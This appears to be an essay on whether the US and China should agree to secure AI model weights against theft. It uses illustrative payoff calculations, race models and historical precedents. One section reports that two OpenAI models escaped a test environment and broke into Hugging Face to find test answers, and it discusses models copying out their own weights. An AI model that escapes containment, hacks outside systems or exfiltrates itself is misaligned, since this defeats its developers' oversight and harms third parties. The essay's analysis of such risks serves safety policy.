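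AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested by early July matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the US frontier by about eight months across a wider range of abilities, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Webster puts the Silicon Valley consensus at roughly six months.

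Guarding weights against theft cannot remove the danger from a model that has already been published. In the earlier example, an attack with the American model would do 100 units of damage to each country, and one with the Chinese model would do 20. If the Chinese lab publishes its weights, guarding that lab makes no difference, because a gang can download the model for free and count on doing 20 units of damage. The gang can then try to steal the American model, with a 10% chance of doing another 80, so the expected damage is 28. If the United States cuts the chance of theft to 5%, the expected damage falls to 24, which leaves six-sevenths of the danger.

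Open-weight models also limit how long hardening can keep an ability from terrorists. If an American lab finishes a model in January and anyone can download an equally good one in July, hardening denies terrorists that model's abilities for six months at most. If stealing the model would have taken two months, hardening delays their access by only four months.

The same limit applies to China's gain from theft. An agreement would cut that gain by between six days and a month, using the invented odds from earlier. Terrorists with the same odds would lose as much. Open weights therefore weaken both the case for an agreement and the case for refusing one.

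A stolen model stops being useful to China once a Chinese lab has built an equal, but it stays useful to terrorists until somebody publishes one. If Chinese labs still caught up in six months but nobody published an equally capable model for two years, a theft that took two months would give China four months' advantage and terrorists twenty-two. The delay in publication would make hardening protect both countries from terrorists for much longer, without increasing what China loses by being unable to steal the model. How much the two states gain from guarding their weights therefore depends heavily on whether China lets its companies keep publishing theirs.

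### What six months can buy

A six-month delay is useful if defenders use it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare for attacks. Anthropic has used it this way, giving Mythos to selected organisations so they can find and repair flaws in their own systems. By July this programme, Project Glasswing, covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs.

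China benefits less from the delay. Project Glasswing included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos. Chinese banks benefit when American companies repair software that both countries use, but they can't use Mythos to check their own systems. They have to wait for a comparable Chinese model, and if its developer publishes it, terrorists get it at the same time. The United States could raise China's *T* considerably by warning Chinese defenders of the flaws that American models find in Chinese systems, but it would be telling a rival about weaknesses that American spies might want to use.

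Six months would help much less against a biological attack. The human immune system can't be patched like software, and a new vaccine usually takes longer than that to develop and distribute. Governments could use the time to tighten checks on who can order synthetic DNA, and Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings recommends screening people who want access to advanced synthesis tools. But a government that hadn't done this in the years before a dangerous model appeared probably wouldn't finish in six months.

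The delay could be much longer for some abilities. AISI cautions that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kimi K3 didn't take full control in any of the 41 browser tests, which suggests that open models might lag further behind on the hardest and most dangerous tasks. If nobody ever published a model with a certain ability, hardening could keep that ability from terrorists indefinitely.

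A single company can end that, though, and companies change their minds about publishing weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba held back the weights of the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6. Webster thinks Alibaba did so for business reasons, because it wants customers for its cloud services. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its largest models.

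### Where Beijing stands on open weights

China has more to lose by ending open releases than by guarding its labs. Cheung and Wang explain that publishing weights partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. Developers around the world improve the models for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open models also win Chinese technology users abroad. At home, the army and the banks can run an open model offline, on secret data, without fear that a supplier will cut them off. China could keep that last benefit by giving weights only to approved institutions, but it would lose most of the others.

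MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see American pressure to restrict open models as a way of holding back its AI. Such pressure would also be awkward for Washington, which has encouraged American companies to publish weights and has no restrictions of its own.

Even so, Chinese experts have begun to discuss limits. At a meeting held in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers. Developers could publish ordinary models after filing them with the government. Frontier models would have to pass a security assessment and would face export controls. Models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any weights that people could use to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. In late July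 a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster explained the idea of tiers to the public. Cheung and Wang wrote in August that the idea had not yet reached legislation.

The export rules China drafted in October would restrict open releases only slightly, since they would license them almost automatically. Within days, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to publish models and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so. As of early December, Chinese companies can still publish models close to the frontier, but the government has a procedure it might one day use to stop them.

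Webster suggests why China might wait to restrict open releases. If American models are six months ahead, any new danger will probably appear in the United States first, and Chinese officials can then block the next open release. This works only if they notice in time. An American lab might discover a dangerous ability and keep quiet about it, or terrorists might find a use for a published model that its developer never tested for.

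A limit on open releases would be much easier to check than a promise not to steal models. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open models are a promising subject for cooperation because researchers anywhere can download them and test whether they meet a standard. They propose a joint working group that could develop shared standards for high-risk open models. If the two governments agreed not to let companies publish models above some level of danger, anyone could see a breach online. Such a limit would also do more against terrorists than hardening alone, but China would lose some of its influence abroad, which is harder to give up than a few months' use of a stolen model.

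### Whether Beijing is as afraid as Washington

China's government could have stopped the release of Kimi K3's weights but didn't. Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He thinks they are confident of their control over the Chinese internet and already regard China as very vulnerable to foreign hackers, so that AI changes the form of the danger more than its size. He also asks whether any group has the skill, the computing power and the wish to attack China and lacks only a better model, and answers "Maybe and maybe not".

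A senior engineer at Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, was less worried. He told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security with them, and the United States, which has enough computing power, already has better models. His company publishes its weights, so he has an interest in believing this. His argument is also weaker for a biological attack, which might require running only one copy of the model.

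Beijing allowed Kimi K3 but may be less calm about a published Mythos. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that concern about models like Mythos has strengthened China's efforts to safeguard its own models. Webster says a cyber disaster caused by a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, much as the Covid pandemic did. A proven case of AI helping someone make a biological weapon might change officials' minds quickly.

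Washington may not put terrorists first either. Under the June executive order, the government cannot use the order's framework for advanced models to make companies get a licence before publishing a model, even a very capable one. Most of what Washington has written about theft concerns rival states. Its restrictions on Mythos show real concern about misuse, but they also keep the model from China. Both governments seem to regard terrorists with AI as a serious danger, but neither has yet given up much of its competitive position to reduce that danger.

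China could fear terrorists half as much as the United States does and still gain by signing, if it gave up little enough in return. The reply to the argument for refusal therefore doesn't depend on the two states being equally afraid. But the public evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that both states fear terrorists more than they value anything they could steal. And as long as Chinese companies publish models six months behind the best, hardening can remove only a small part of the danger that both governments describe.

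### Models that copy themselves

Hardening also protects against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the lab. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models found a flaw in the company's closed test environment, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests. There is no report that they copied their own weights. A model that did so could run on rented or hijacked computers, where its developer couldn't switch it off.

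A cap on outgoing data slows any attempt to send the weights out, whether by a gang or by the model itself. Requiring two people to approve each copy also helps. But a model that writes much of a lab's software may have as much access as a trusted employee, and could perhaps weaken the defences from inside. The lab would have to limit and monitor the model's access as it does its staff's.

Neither China nor the United States can prevent the other's models from escaping, and both could suffer if either country's model did. Xi has called for AI to remain "always under human control". Open-weight models also undermine this reason for hardening less than they undermine the fear of terrorists. A terrorist may be content with a free model that is six months old, but the availability of that model doesn't make the escape of a newer and more capable one less dangerous.

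## Whether the shared gain outweighs the laggard's loss

Nobody knows how much a stolen model would be worth to Beijing or how much harm terrorists could do with one. But a simple calculation with invented numbers can show which of these quantities determines whether the laggard signs, and how wrong a guess would have to be to change the answer.

### The two accounts in numbers

The laggard's net gain from an agreement is *T* + *P* − *S* − *C*. It gains from the reduced danger from terrorists (*T*) and from better protection against the leader's spies (*P*). It loses what it would have stolen from the leader (*S*) and pays to secure its labs (*C*). The leader's net gain has the same four terms, except that the leader gains when the laggard steals less and loses when its own spies learn less.

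The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, and the odds differ slightly from those in earlier examples. It may help to think of one unit as a billion dollars.

Suppose terrorists have a 4% chance of stealing a leading model next year, and an agreement would cut this to 1%. An attack with the model would do 500 units of harm to each country, so the lower risk is worth 15 units to each. The agreement would also cut the laggard's chance of stealing a model from 30% to 10%. A theft would benefit the laggard by 100 units and harm the leader by 100, so this cut loses the laggard 20 units and gains the leader 20. The laggard also gains 4 units from better protection against the leader's spies, and the leader loses 4. Each country spends the equivalent of 2 units on hardening its labs.

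The laggard ends up with 15 + 4 − 20 − 2 = −3, and the leader with 15 + 20 − 4 − 2 = 29. The laggard refuses, as expected from the original argument, but its net loss is small. It would sign if an attack harmed it by more than 600 units instead of 500, or if a stolen model were worth less than 85 units instead of 100.

These figures apply if the leader would do nothing without an agreement. Suppose instead that it would harden its labs anyway, and that this alone would cut the terrorists' chance to 3% and the laggard's to 15%. The agreement's only effect on these chances would then be to lower them further, to 1% and 10%. The laggard would net 10 + 4 − 5 − 2 = 7 and the leader 10 + 5 − 4 − 2 = 9. (The leader's cost should be a little below 2, since it would have paid for some of the work anyway.) The laggard would now sign even if an attack did only 200 units of harm.

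When the leader hardens alone, the laggard loses thefts worth 15 units and gains only 5 units of safety from terrorists, and it cannot prevent this net loss of 10. Signing then gains it 7 units, which leaves it 3 units worse off than today, as it would have been under the other agreement. But refusing would now leave it 10 units worse off, so signing is the better choice.

Open-weight models reduce what either state gains from guarding its labs. If these models halved the terrorist term in the case where the leader would otherwise do nothing, the laggard would lose 10.5 units by signing. Each entry in the table lists the laggard's figure first and the leader's second.

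| Illustrative units (laggard / leader) | Leader would do nothing | Leader would harden anyway | Leader would do nothing, open weights halve the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less terrorist danger | +15 / +15 | +10 / +10 | +7.5 / +7.5 |
| Less spying by the leader | +4 / −4 | +4 / −4 | +4 / −4 |
| Fewer thefts by the laggard | −20 / +20 | −5 / +5 | −20 / +20 |
| Cost of hardening | −2 / −2 | −2 / −2 | −2 / −2 |
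| Net gain | −3 / +29 | +7 / +9 | −10.5 / +21.5 |
| Joint surplus | 26 | 16 | 11 |

If the leader would harden anyway, halving the terrorist term still leaves the laggard with a gain of 2, so it signs. On these numbers, the laggard's decision therefore depends more on what the leader would do without an agreement than on whether terrorists can download a fairly good model for free.

### Who would have to pay

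The joint surplus is the sum of the two net gains. The theft entries cancel because the leader gains exactly what the laggard gives up, and the spying entries also cancel. This leaves the benefit to both states from fewer terrorist attacks, minus what both pay for security. In the case where the leader would do nothing, that is 30 − 4 = 26.

If theft merely moves value from one state to the other, the imbalance can't rule out a worthwhile agreement; it only determines which state must pay the other. Here the leader could pay the laggard between 3 and 29 units and both would gain. A payment of 16 would leave each with a net gain of 13.

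Real theft isn't a pure transfer, because the leader keeps its copy of the model. The leader might lose less than the laggard gains, if Chinese companies used the stolen model to design medicines, or more, if Chinese hackers used it against American power stations. In the case where the leader would do nothing, the joint surplus would be 6 even if a theft did the leader no harm. If open weights halve the terrorist term, an agreement is worthwhile only if a theft harms the leader by more than 45 units. So the result that payment can always repair the deal is fairly safe when the shared danger is large, but much less so when it is small.

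Even if the shared gain outweighs the laggard's loss, the two governments may not agree on how to divide the surplus. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to keep, because a state that cheats stands to lose many years of benefits. But each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms, because it would have to live with a poor bargain for just as long.

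If the 26 units recurred every year for ten years, the difference between a yearly payment of 5 and one of 25 would total 200 units. China might well wait a year or two for the larger payment. But waiting would be risky because American labs could harden their weights in the meantime. China would then gain 7 units by signing without any payment, and Washington would see little reason to offer one.

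### When a state counts its rival's gain as a loss

The analysis so far assumes that each government cares only about its own total. Realism, a school of international relations, holds that this is naive. No world government protects states from each other, so a state has to worry that its partner will gain more from an agreement and later use the advantage against it. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) made this the main objection to scholars who thought international institutions could make cooperation fairly easy.

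To put the worry into the calculation, suppose the laggard subtracts *w* times the leader's gain from its own. If the leader would harden anyway, the laggard's score for signing is

7 − 9*w*.

The weight *w* measures how much the laggard minds the leader's gains. At *w* = 0 the laggard cares only about itself, and at *w* = 1 it minds each unit the leader gains as much as losing a unit itself. If *w* is above 7/9, or about 0.78, the laggard's score for the agreement is negative, and it refuses even though the agreement would make it better off.

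If *w* is below 1, the leader can solve the problem by transferring 1 unit to the laggard. Both then gain 8, and the laggard's score becomes 8 − 8*w*, which is positive. At *w* = 1 the score is zero and neither state gains by signing. No other division would help, because each state then cares only about the difference between their gains, and any change that helps one hurts the other.

Grieco's own formula leads to the same conclusion. It defines a state's satisfaction as its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds it, where *k* is the state's sensitivity to gaps. If the laggard gains 7 and the leader gains 9, the laggard's satisfaction is 7 − 2*k*, so it refuses once *k* is above 3.5. If both gain 8, there is no gap, and the laggard signs whatever the value of *k*. On this formula, the realist objection applies to unequal agreements, and an equal division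 answers it.

However, a fair division is harder to find the more each state minds the other's gain. In the case where the leader would do nothing, any payment between 3 and 29 would work if neither state minded the other's gain. If both had a *w* of 0.5, the payment would have to be between about 12 and 20. At *w* = 1, only a payment of exactly 16 would avoid an apparent loss to one of them. Two governments that can't measure these quantities are unlikely to settle on a payment that precise.

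The size of *w* depends on what the rival could do with its gain. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that states' concern about relative gains comes from the constraints they face, not from a fixed preference for being ahead. In his formal model, states care about their own welfare, and a rival's gain becomes a threat when the rival could benefit from turning it into military force.

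For hardening, this means the laggard shouldn't give all the leader's gains and losses equal weight. The 10 units that the leader gains from fewer terrorist attacks are mostly lives saved and damage to banks avoided, and Washington can't do much to China with those. Fewer thefts, worth 5 units, preserve an American lead that might have military uses, while the loss of spying, worth 4 units, weakens that lead. If the laggard counts only these two items against the agreement, its score is 7 − *w*, and it signs even at *w* = 1. But if the leader would otherwise do nothing, the same two items come to 16, and the laggard has much more to worry about.

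Subtracting the leader's gain can also count the rivalry twice. A stolen model may be worth 100 units to Beijing largely because it reduces an American advantage. In that case, *S* already includes some of the concern about relative gains, and the subtraction would exaggerate the laggard's reluctance.

Brundage and Werner (2025) make a similar distinction in political terms in *America First Meets Safety First*. They think that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power. They hoped President Trump's taste for deals based on shared interests rather than shared values would make a narrow agreement on common dangers possible. They also expect China to build very capable AI whatever Washington does, which is a reason for the United States not to value every month of its lead as though the lead might be permanent.

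Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Only the United States and China have models near the frontier, so their situation is closer to the two-state case. Snidal also found that the concern matters much less if the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated.

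A state gains by stealing model weights whether or not its rival does, so it has an incentive to break a promise not to steal. It often lacks that incentive with a promise to secure its own weights, because breaking it may make its labs the easier target for terrorists. Concern about relative gains should therefore undermine a ban on spying more than it undermines an agreement to guard labs.

In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons why states are sensitive to gaps. One such reason may be especially strong in AI. A government that expects the first country with a superintelligence to dominate the rest will worry about a small gap today far more than the gap's present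 military value would justify. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this as a "winner's advantage" that ranges from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A government's belief that this advantage is close to 1 would push *w* close to 1 as well.

Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit suggest that Washington separates the two kinds of gain. He said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which implies a high *w* wherever the lead is at stake. But in the same interview, according to AsiaOne, he said that competition had nothing to do with the agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations. Hardening falls between these two cases because it reduces a shared danger but also affects the lead.

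### How a theft changes the race

The calculation assumes that a theft only moves value between two states. Formal models of technology races suggest that a theft can also make both sides more careless.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward rivals, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

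Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. That gives the laggard just under a 10% chance of success, which is worth just under 0.1 to it. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50% chance of an outcome it values at 0.2, which is worth 0.1, so it has no reason to overtake. The highest safety level the leader can choose without making racing the better option for the laggard is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

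Now suppose the laggard halves the gap by stealing. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The theft also leaves the laggard worse off, because the value it gets from letting the leader win falls from 0.1 to 0.05.

That result is too neat to apply directly to China, because the only prize in this model comes at the end of the race. A real laggard could use a stolen AI model for research or spying straight away. Still, a shared danger of this kind would count for both states. Suppose a successful theft raised the chance of a disaster by five percentage points, and each country would lose 500 units in that disaster. Each theft would then mean an expected loss of 25 units for both countries, and an agreement that cut the chance of theft by 20 points would be worth another 5 to each. If the leader would otherwise do nothing,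 the laggard's result would rise from −3 to +2.

A narrower gap does less harm when luck decides most of the outcome, because a state then gains little by cutting its precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes the model so that the state with the higher score is only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 98% chance when it is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one and researchers can foresee what more effort will achieve. Much of today's AI development appears to meet both conditions.

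They also let the losing state's precautions count towards safety, since a country can cause an accident without winning the race. This makes both states less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and can rely on the other's. In the version where neither state knows how capable it is, if both contribute equally to safety and enmity is 0.8, each takes 60% of the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered (unless both would take every precaution anyway). Security against terrorists has the same structure, and an agreement that fixes how much each state must do could keep both from spending too little.

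The same literature bears on spying, because hardening leaves each state knowing less about the other's progress. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, but that isn't a realistic goal for a government. With two teams, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. At an enmity of 1, it is about 67% either way.

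Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that two states can relax if they learn their capabilities are far apart, but may cut precautions drastically if they learn they are close. They find that knowing the rival's capability makes the race riskier only when the race is highly decisive. Their example of harmful ignorance is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned their mistake, they had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had built 4.

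The calculation assumes that China gains exactly as much as the United States loses when it loses insight. If having less insight made the United States rush, China would share the loss, and the joint surplus would be smaller than 26. But if the two countries are within months of each other in a decisive race, both might be safer not knowing how close they are.

Other work casts doubt on whether keeping the laggard behind makes a race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when two states are only moderately hostile, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In a very hostile race, a capable laggard may cut corners while it is behind, and the shared risk can fall once it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the finding in its title from an experiment on a simplified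 race. If China cut corners while behind, American hardening would add a risk that the calculation leaves out, because it would keep China behind for longer.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds a concern about later agreements. In its model of competing firms, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. When firms can't see well whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that another will give up first. Two states with very well-guarded labs might therefore find it harder to agree on a pause, unless they allowed some other way to check on each other.

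These models differ too much on the effect of a narrower gap to settle whether the joint surplus is larger or smaller than the simple sum. They are more consistent on hostility. In most of them, the race becomes more dangerous as enmity rises, so an agreement's effect on relations could matter as much as its effect on security.

### Paying in chips

If the leader has to compensate the laggard, chips are the obvious thing to offer, since China is short of them and the United States controls the best ones. Washington's decisions in 2026 show what it has been willing to give up.

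A rule published in January let American companies apply to sell China some older AI chips. Officials would consider applications that met extra security requirements case by case, instead of presuming they should refuse them. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200 and a roughly comparable one from AMD. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to speed up the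 H200 approvals.

There is no public sign that Washington asked for better security at Chinese labs in return. These chips now give it little leverage, since Beijing won't give up much for something its companies can already get permission to buy. Washington could still offer the more than 2.5 million chips it had not approved, but China may not want them. On 20 November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he said was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Earlier that week Nvidia had said it was no longer shipping the chip to China, despite the approvals.

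China would probably value the newest chips much more, and in November Washington moved to cut off one way Chinese companies were using them, which was to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, that requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as a large increase in scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing, because the government thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up somewhere unauthorised.

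The administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, though he could have held it back as a concession. But according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump also suggested that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Four days after the rule, Bessent said no further restrictions were needed. So the administration adjusts chip policy to suit its relations with Beijing, but it has shown no willingness to sell China the most advanced chips, whatever China offers.

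Congress makes a promise of chips harder to believe. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and some senators want Congress to be able to review licences for sales to China. Beijing would have to consider that a future Congress could stop deliveries after Chinese labs had spent money on security and locked out American intruders.

Giving the laggard chips also reduces the lead that the leader hopes to protect, because chips help the laggard train its next model and would make a stolen one more useful. Suppose each unit of benefit that chips bring China reduces the United States' lead by 2 units. In the case where the leader would do nothing, the laggard needs 3 units to agree, so the leader would give up 6 of the 29 units it gains. If open weights halve the terrorist term, the laggard needs 10.5 units, so the leader would give up 21 of its 21.5, almost the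 entire gain.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology to reduce enmity. As a rough test, their formula implies that this is wise only if the gift reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. In the earlier example, the leader was 0.4 ahead and could maintain a safety level of 0.5. If a gift of technology halved that lead, it would have to cut enmity from 0.8 to below 0.4 before the leader could be more careful than it was. A shipment of chips seems unlikely to reduce enmity between Washington and Beijing by that much.

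### Paying in access and knowledge

The leader could instead let approved Chinese users query a model that it would otherwise withhold, which would partly replace the stolen copy. If this supervised access reduced the value of a theft from 100 to 60 units, and the harm to the leader by as much, signing would lose the laggard 12 units instead of 20. Its result would rise from −3 to +5, before counting any benefit from the access itself. The leader would still have 21, minus whatever China learned from the answers. China could learn a lot, since its companies could use the answers for distillation, so the leader would have to limit what users could ask and how often.

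Access has an advantage over chips, which the leader can't recall, because the leader can withdraw it. This matters because neither government can take the other to court for breaking the agreement. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up trying to build the most powerful kind. A single large transfer fails in the model because the laggard can take it and keep racing. A promise of regular transfers also fails, because the laggard foresees that the leader will have no reason to keep sharing once it is far enough ahead, and so refuses the deal.

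Sharing technology can succeed where both kinds of payment fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. When the stakes are high, this works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, because a laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead has no reason to share.

Mutual hardening requires less of the laggard, which could keep building the best models it can. It also gives the leader a more lasting reason to compensate the laggard, since terrorists could steal weights from a poorly guarded Chinese lab in any year. But China would face a similar problem if it received American help only once and had to keep its labs secure indefinitely. It would be safer with a benefit that lasted as long as it complied and that it could do without if Washington stopped providing it.

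The best compensation is worth much more to the laggard than the leader loses by providing it. Warnings about flaws in Chinese banks' software might qualify. If a year of warnings were worth 4 units to China and the United States lost 1 unit in spying opportunities, China would go from −3 to +1 and the United States from 29 to 28. The warnings would also make attacks with any model less damaging, including a model that terrorists had downloaded for free. But if the warnings were worth only 1 unit to China, it would still be at −2, and only Beijing knows how highly it values them.

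### Silence on espionage and a lower security level

The two governments could also change the agreement so that the laggard loses less. The simplest way is to leave out any limits on spying. Each state would promise to secure its own labs, without promising to stop trying to get into the other's.

Whether the laggard gains can depend on whether it also promises not to steal. If the leader would harden anyway, the laggard gains 7 units from an agreement that cuts its chance of stealing the leader's weights from 15% to 10%. If it also promised not to steal, and kept its word, that chance would fall to zero. It would give up 15 units instead of 5 and end with a net loss of 3, while the leader's gain would rise from 9 to 19. The joint surplus would stay at 16, so the promise would only move 10 units from the laggard to the leader. China, as the laggard, would then demand a payment or an American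 promise in return worth at least 3 units to it.

Silence would do Washington some political harm, because critics could accuse it of tolerating theft, but it would avoid giving anything up for a promise it can't verify. The leader should be willing to drop the promise if it doubts that the laggard would keep it, because the promise would then be worth much less than 10 units.

A lower security level works similarly. Suppose the leader would do nothing without an agreement, and an agreement to reach only SL3, which stops most gangs but not the best spies, cut the terrorists' chance from 4% to 1.5% and the laggard's from 30% to 22%. If the spying entries also fell to 2 units and the cost to 1, the laggard would net 12.5 + 2 − 8 − 1 = 5.5, and the leader 12.5 + 8 − 2 − 1 = 17.5. The joint surplus would be 23, only slightly less than the 26 from the stricter agreement, and neither side would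 have to pay the other.

A low agreed level works because the last improvements in security do much more against spies than against terrorists. If better criminal tools forced the two states to a higher level, each increase would take more from the laggard. The two governments could agree in advance to review the level every year, with neither able to raise it alone. The United States could exceed the agreed level at home at any time, so a low level would limit American security less than it would limit what China's labs are required to do.

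### Doing it in stages

Critics of arms control expect China to accept the benefits of an agreement and ignore its duties. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants such agreements because American law would make the United States comply while China cheated, and because rules that slowed everyone else would help China catch up. They also call verification of AI agreements almost impossible.

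Their argument about catching up applies poorly to hardening. Guarding weights slows American research a little, but it also closes off one of China's ways of catching up, so a hardening agreement doesn't obviously favor the laggard. The argument about cheating is more serious, especially if the United States pays in advance. If it handed over 16 units on signing and China did nothing to secure its labs, China would keep the payment and save the cost of hardening.

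The United States could limit that loss by dividing the 16 units into four instalments of 4 and providing each one only after inspectors confirmed that China had completed a step. Each step would be something inspectors could check without learning how a lab defends itself, such as moving the weights to guarded buildings with the right hardware. If China stopped after the first instalment, the United States would have lost 4 units instead of 16. China would be protected too, because it would never be more than one step ahead of the instalments it had received.

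The order of the steps affects the laggard's losses. An agreement could begin with measures that work well against criminals, such as vetting staff, and leave protection against tampered hardware for later. Both countries would then get much of the shared benefit early, and China would postpone the measures that mainly lock out American spies. China would gain little from the delay itself, but its labs would have more time to find the money and trained staff they need.

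China might prefer that the strictest steps take effect only once the gap between the two countries' models had nearly closed and it had little left to steal. But Washington is free to harden its own labs sooner, and it would have no reason to leave them vulnerable in the meantime. Such a schedule could delay only the two governments' obligations to each other.

Any schedule with a fixed end is weakest at its last stage. After the United States makes its final payment, China can neglect security at its labs without risking another, and if China finishes the work before then, Washington may be tempted to withhold the payment. An agreement without an end date avoids this. The two countries could exchange flaw warnings for inspections each year for as long as both found it useful, and either could stop without having lost more than one year's warnings or inspections.

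## What happened when earlier leaders and laggards made such agreements

Rival governments have bargained over technology when one of them was well ahead. In 2015 China signed a pledge that seemed to favour the United States. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for atomic energy in 1946, but in 1968 it joined the United States in a treaty to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The laggard's concessions and the risks it took by refusing differed greatly across these cases.

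### China's pledge of 2015

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither the Chinese nor the US government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the pledge applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It left both governments free to spy for military or political reasons. They also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline.

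The United States was ahead in most of the technology at stake, and by its own account it gave up nothing. In The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the American government didn't spy online for commercial gain, and Xi said China strongly opposed the theft of commercial secrets. China could therefore agree without admitting anything. But if the American accusations were true, China was promising to give up a real source of foreign technology.

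China signed partly because refusing risked American penalties, although the argument that a laggard won't stop stealing implies that it should have refused. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* says that American officials gave China a paper in December 2013 that discussed sanctions and indictments if matters didn't improve. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In August 2015 the Washington Post reported that the administration planned to put sanctions on Chinese companies before Xi's visit. Meng Jianzhu, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo, hurried to Washington, and the two sides reached a deal after talking all night in a hotel, as *How the Next U.S. President Can Contain China in Cyberspace* recounts.

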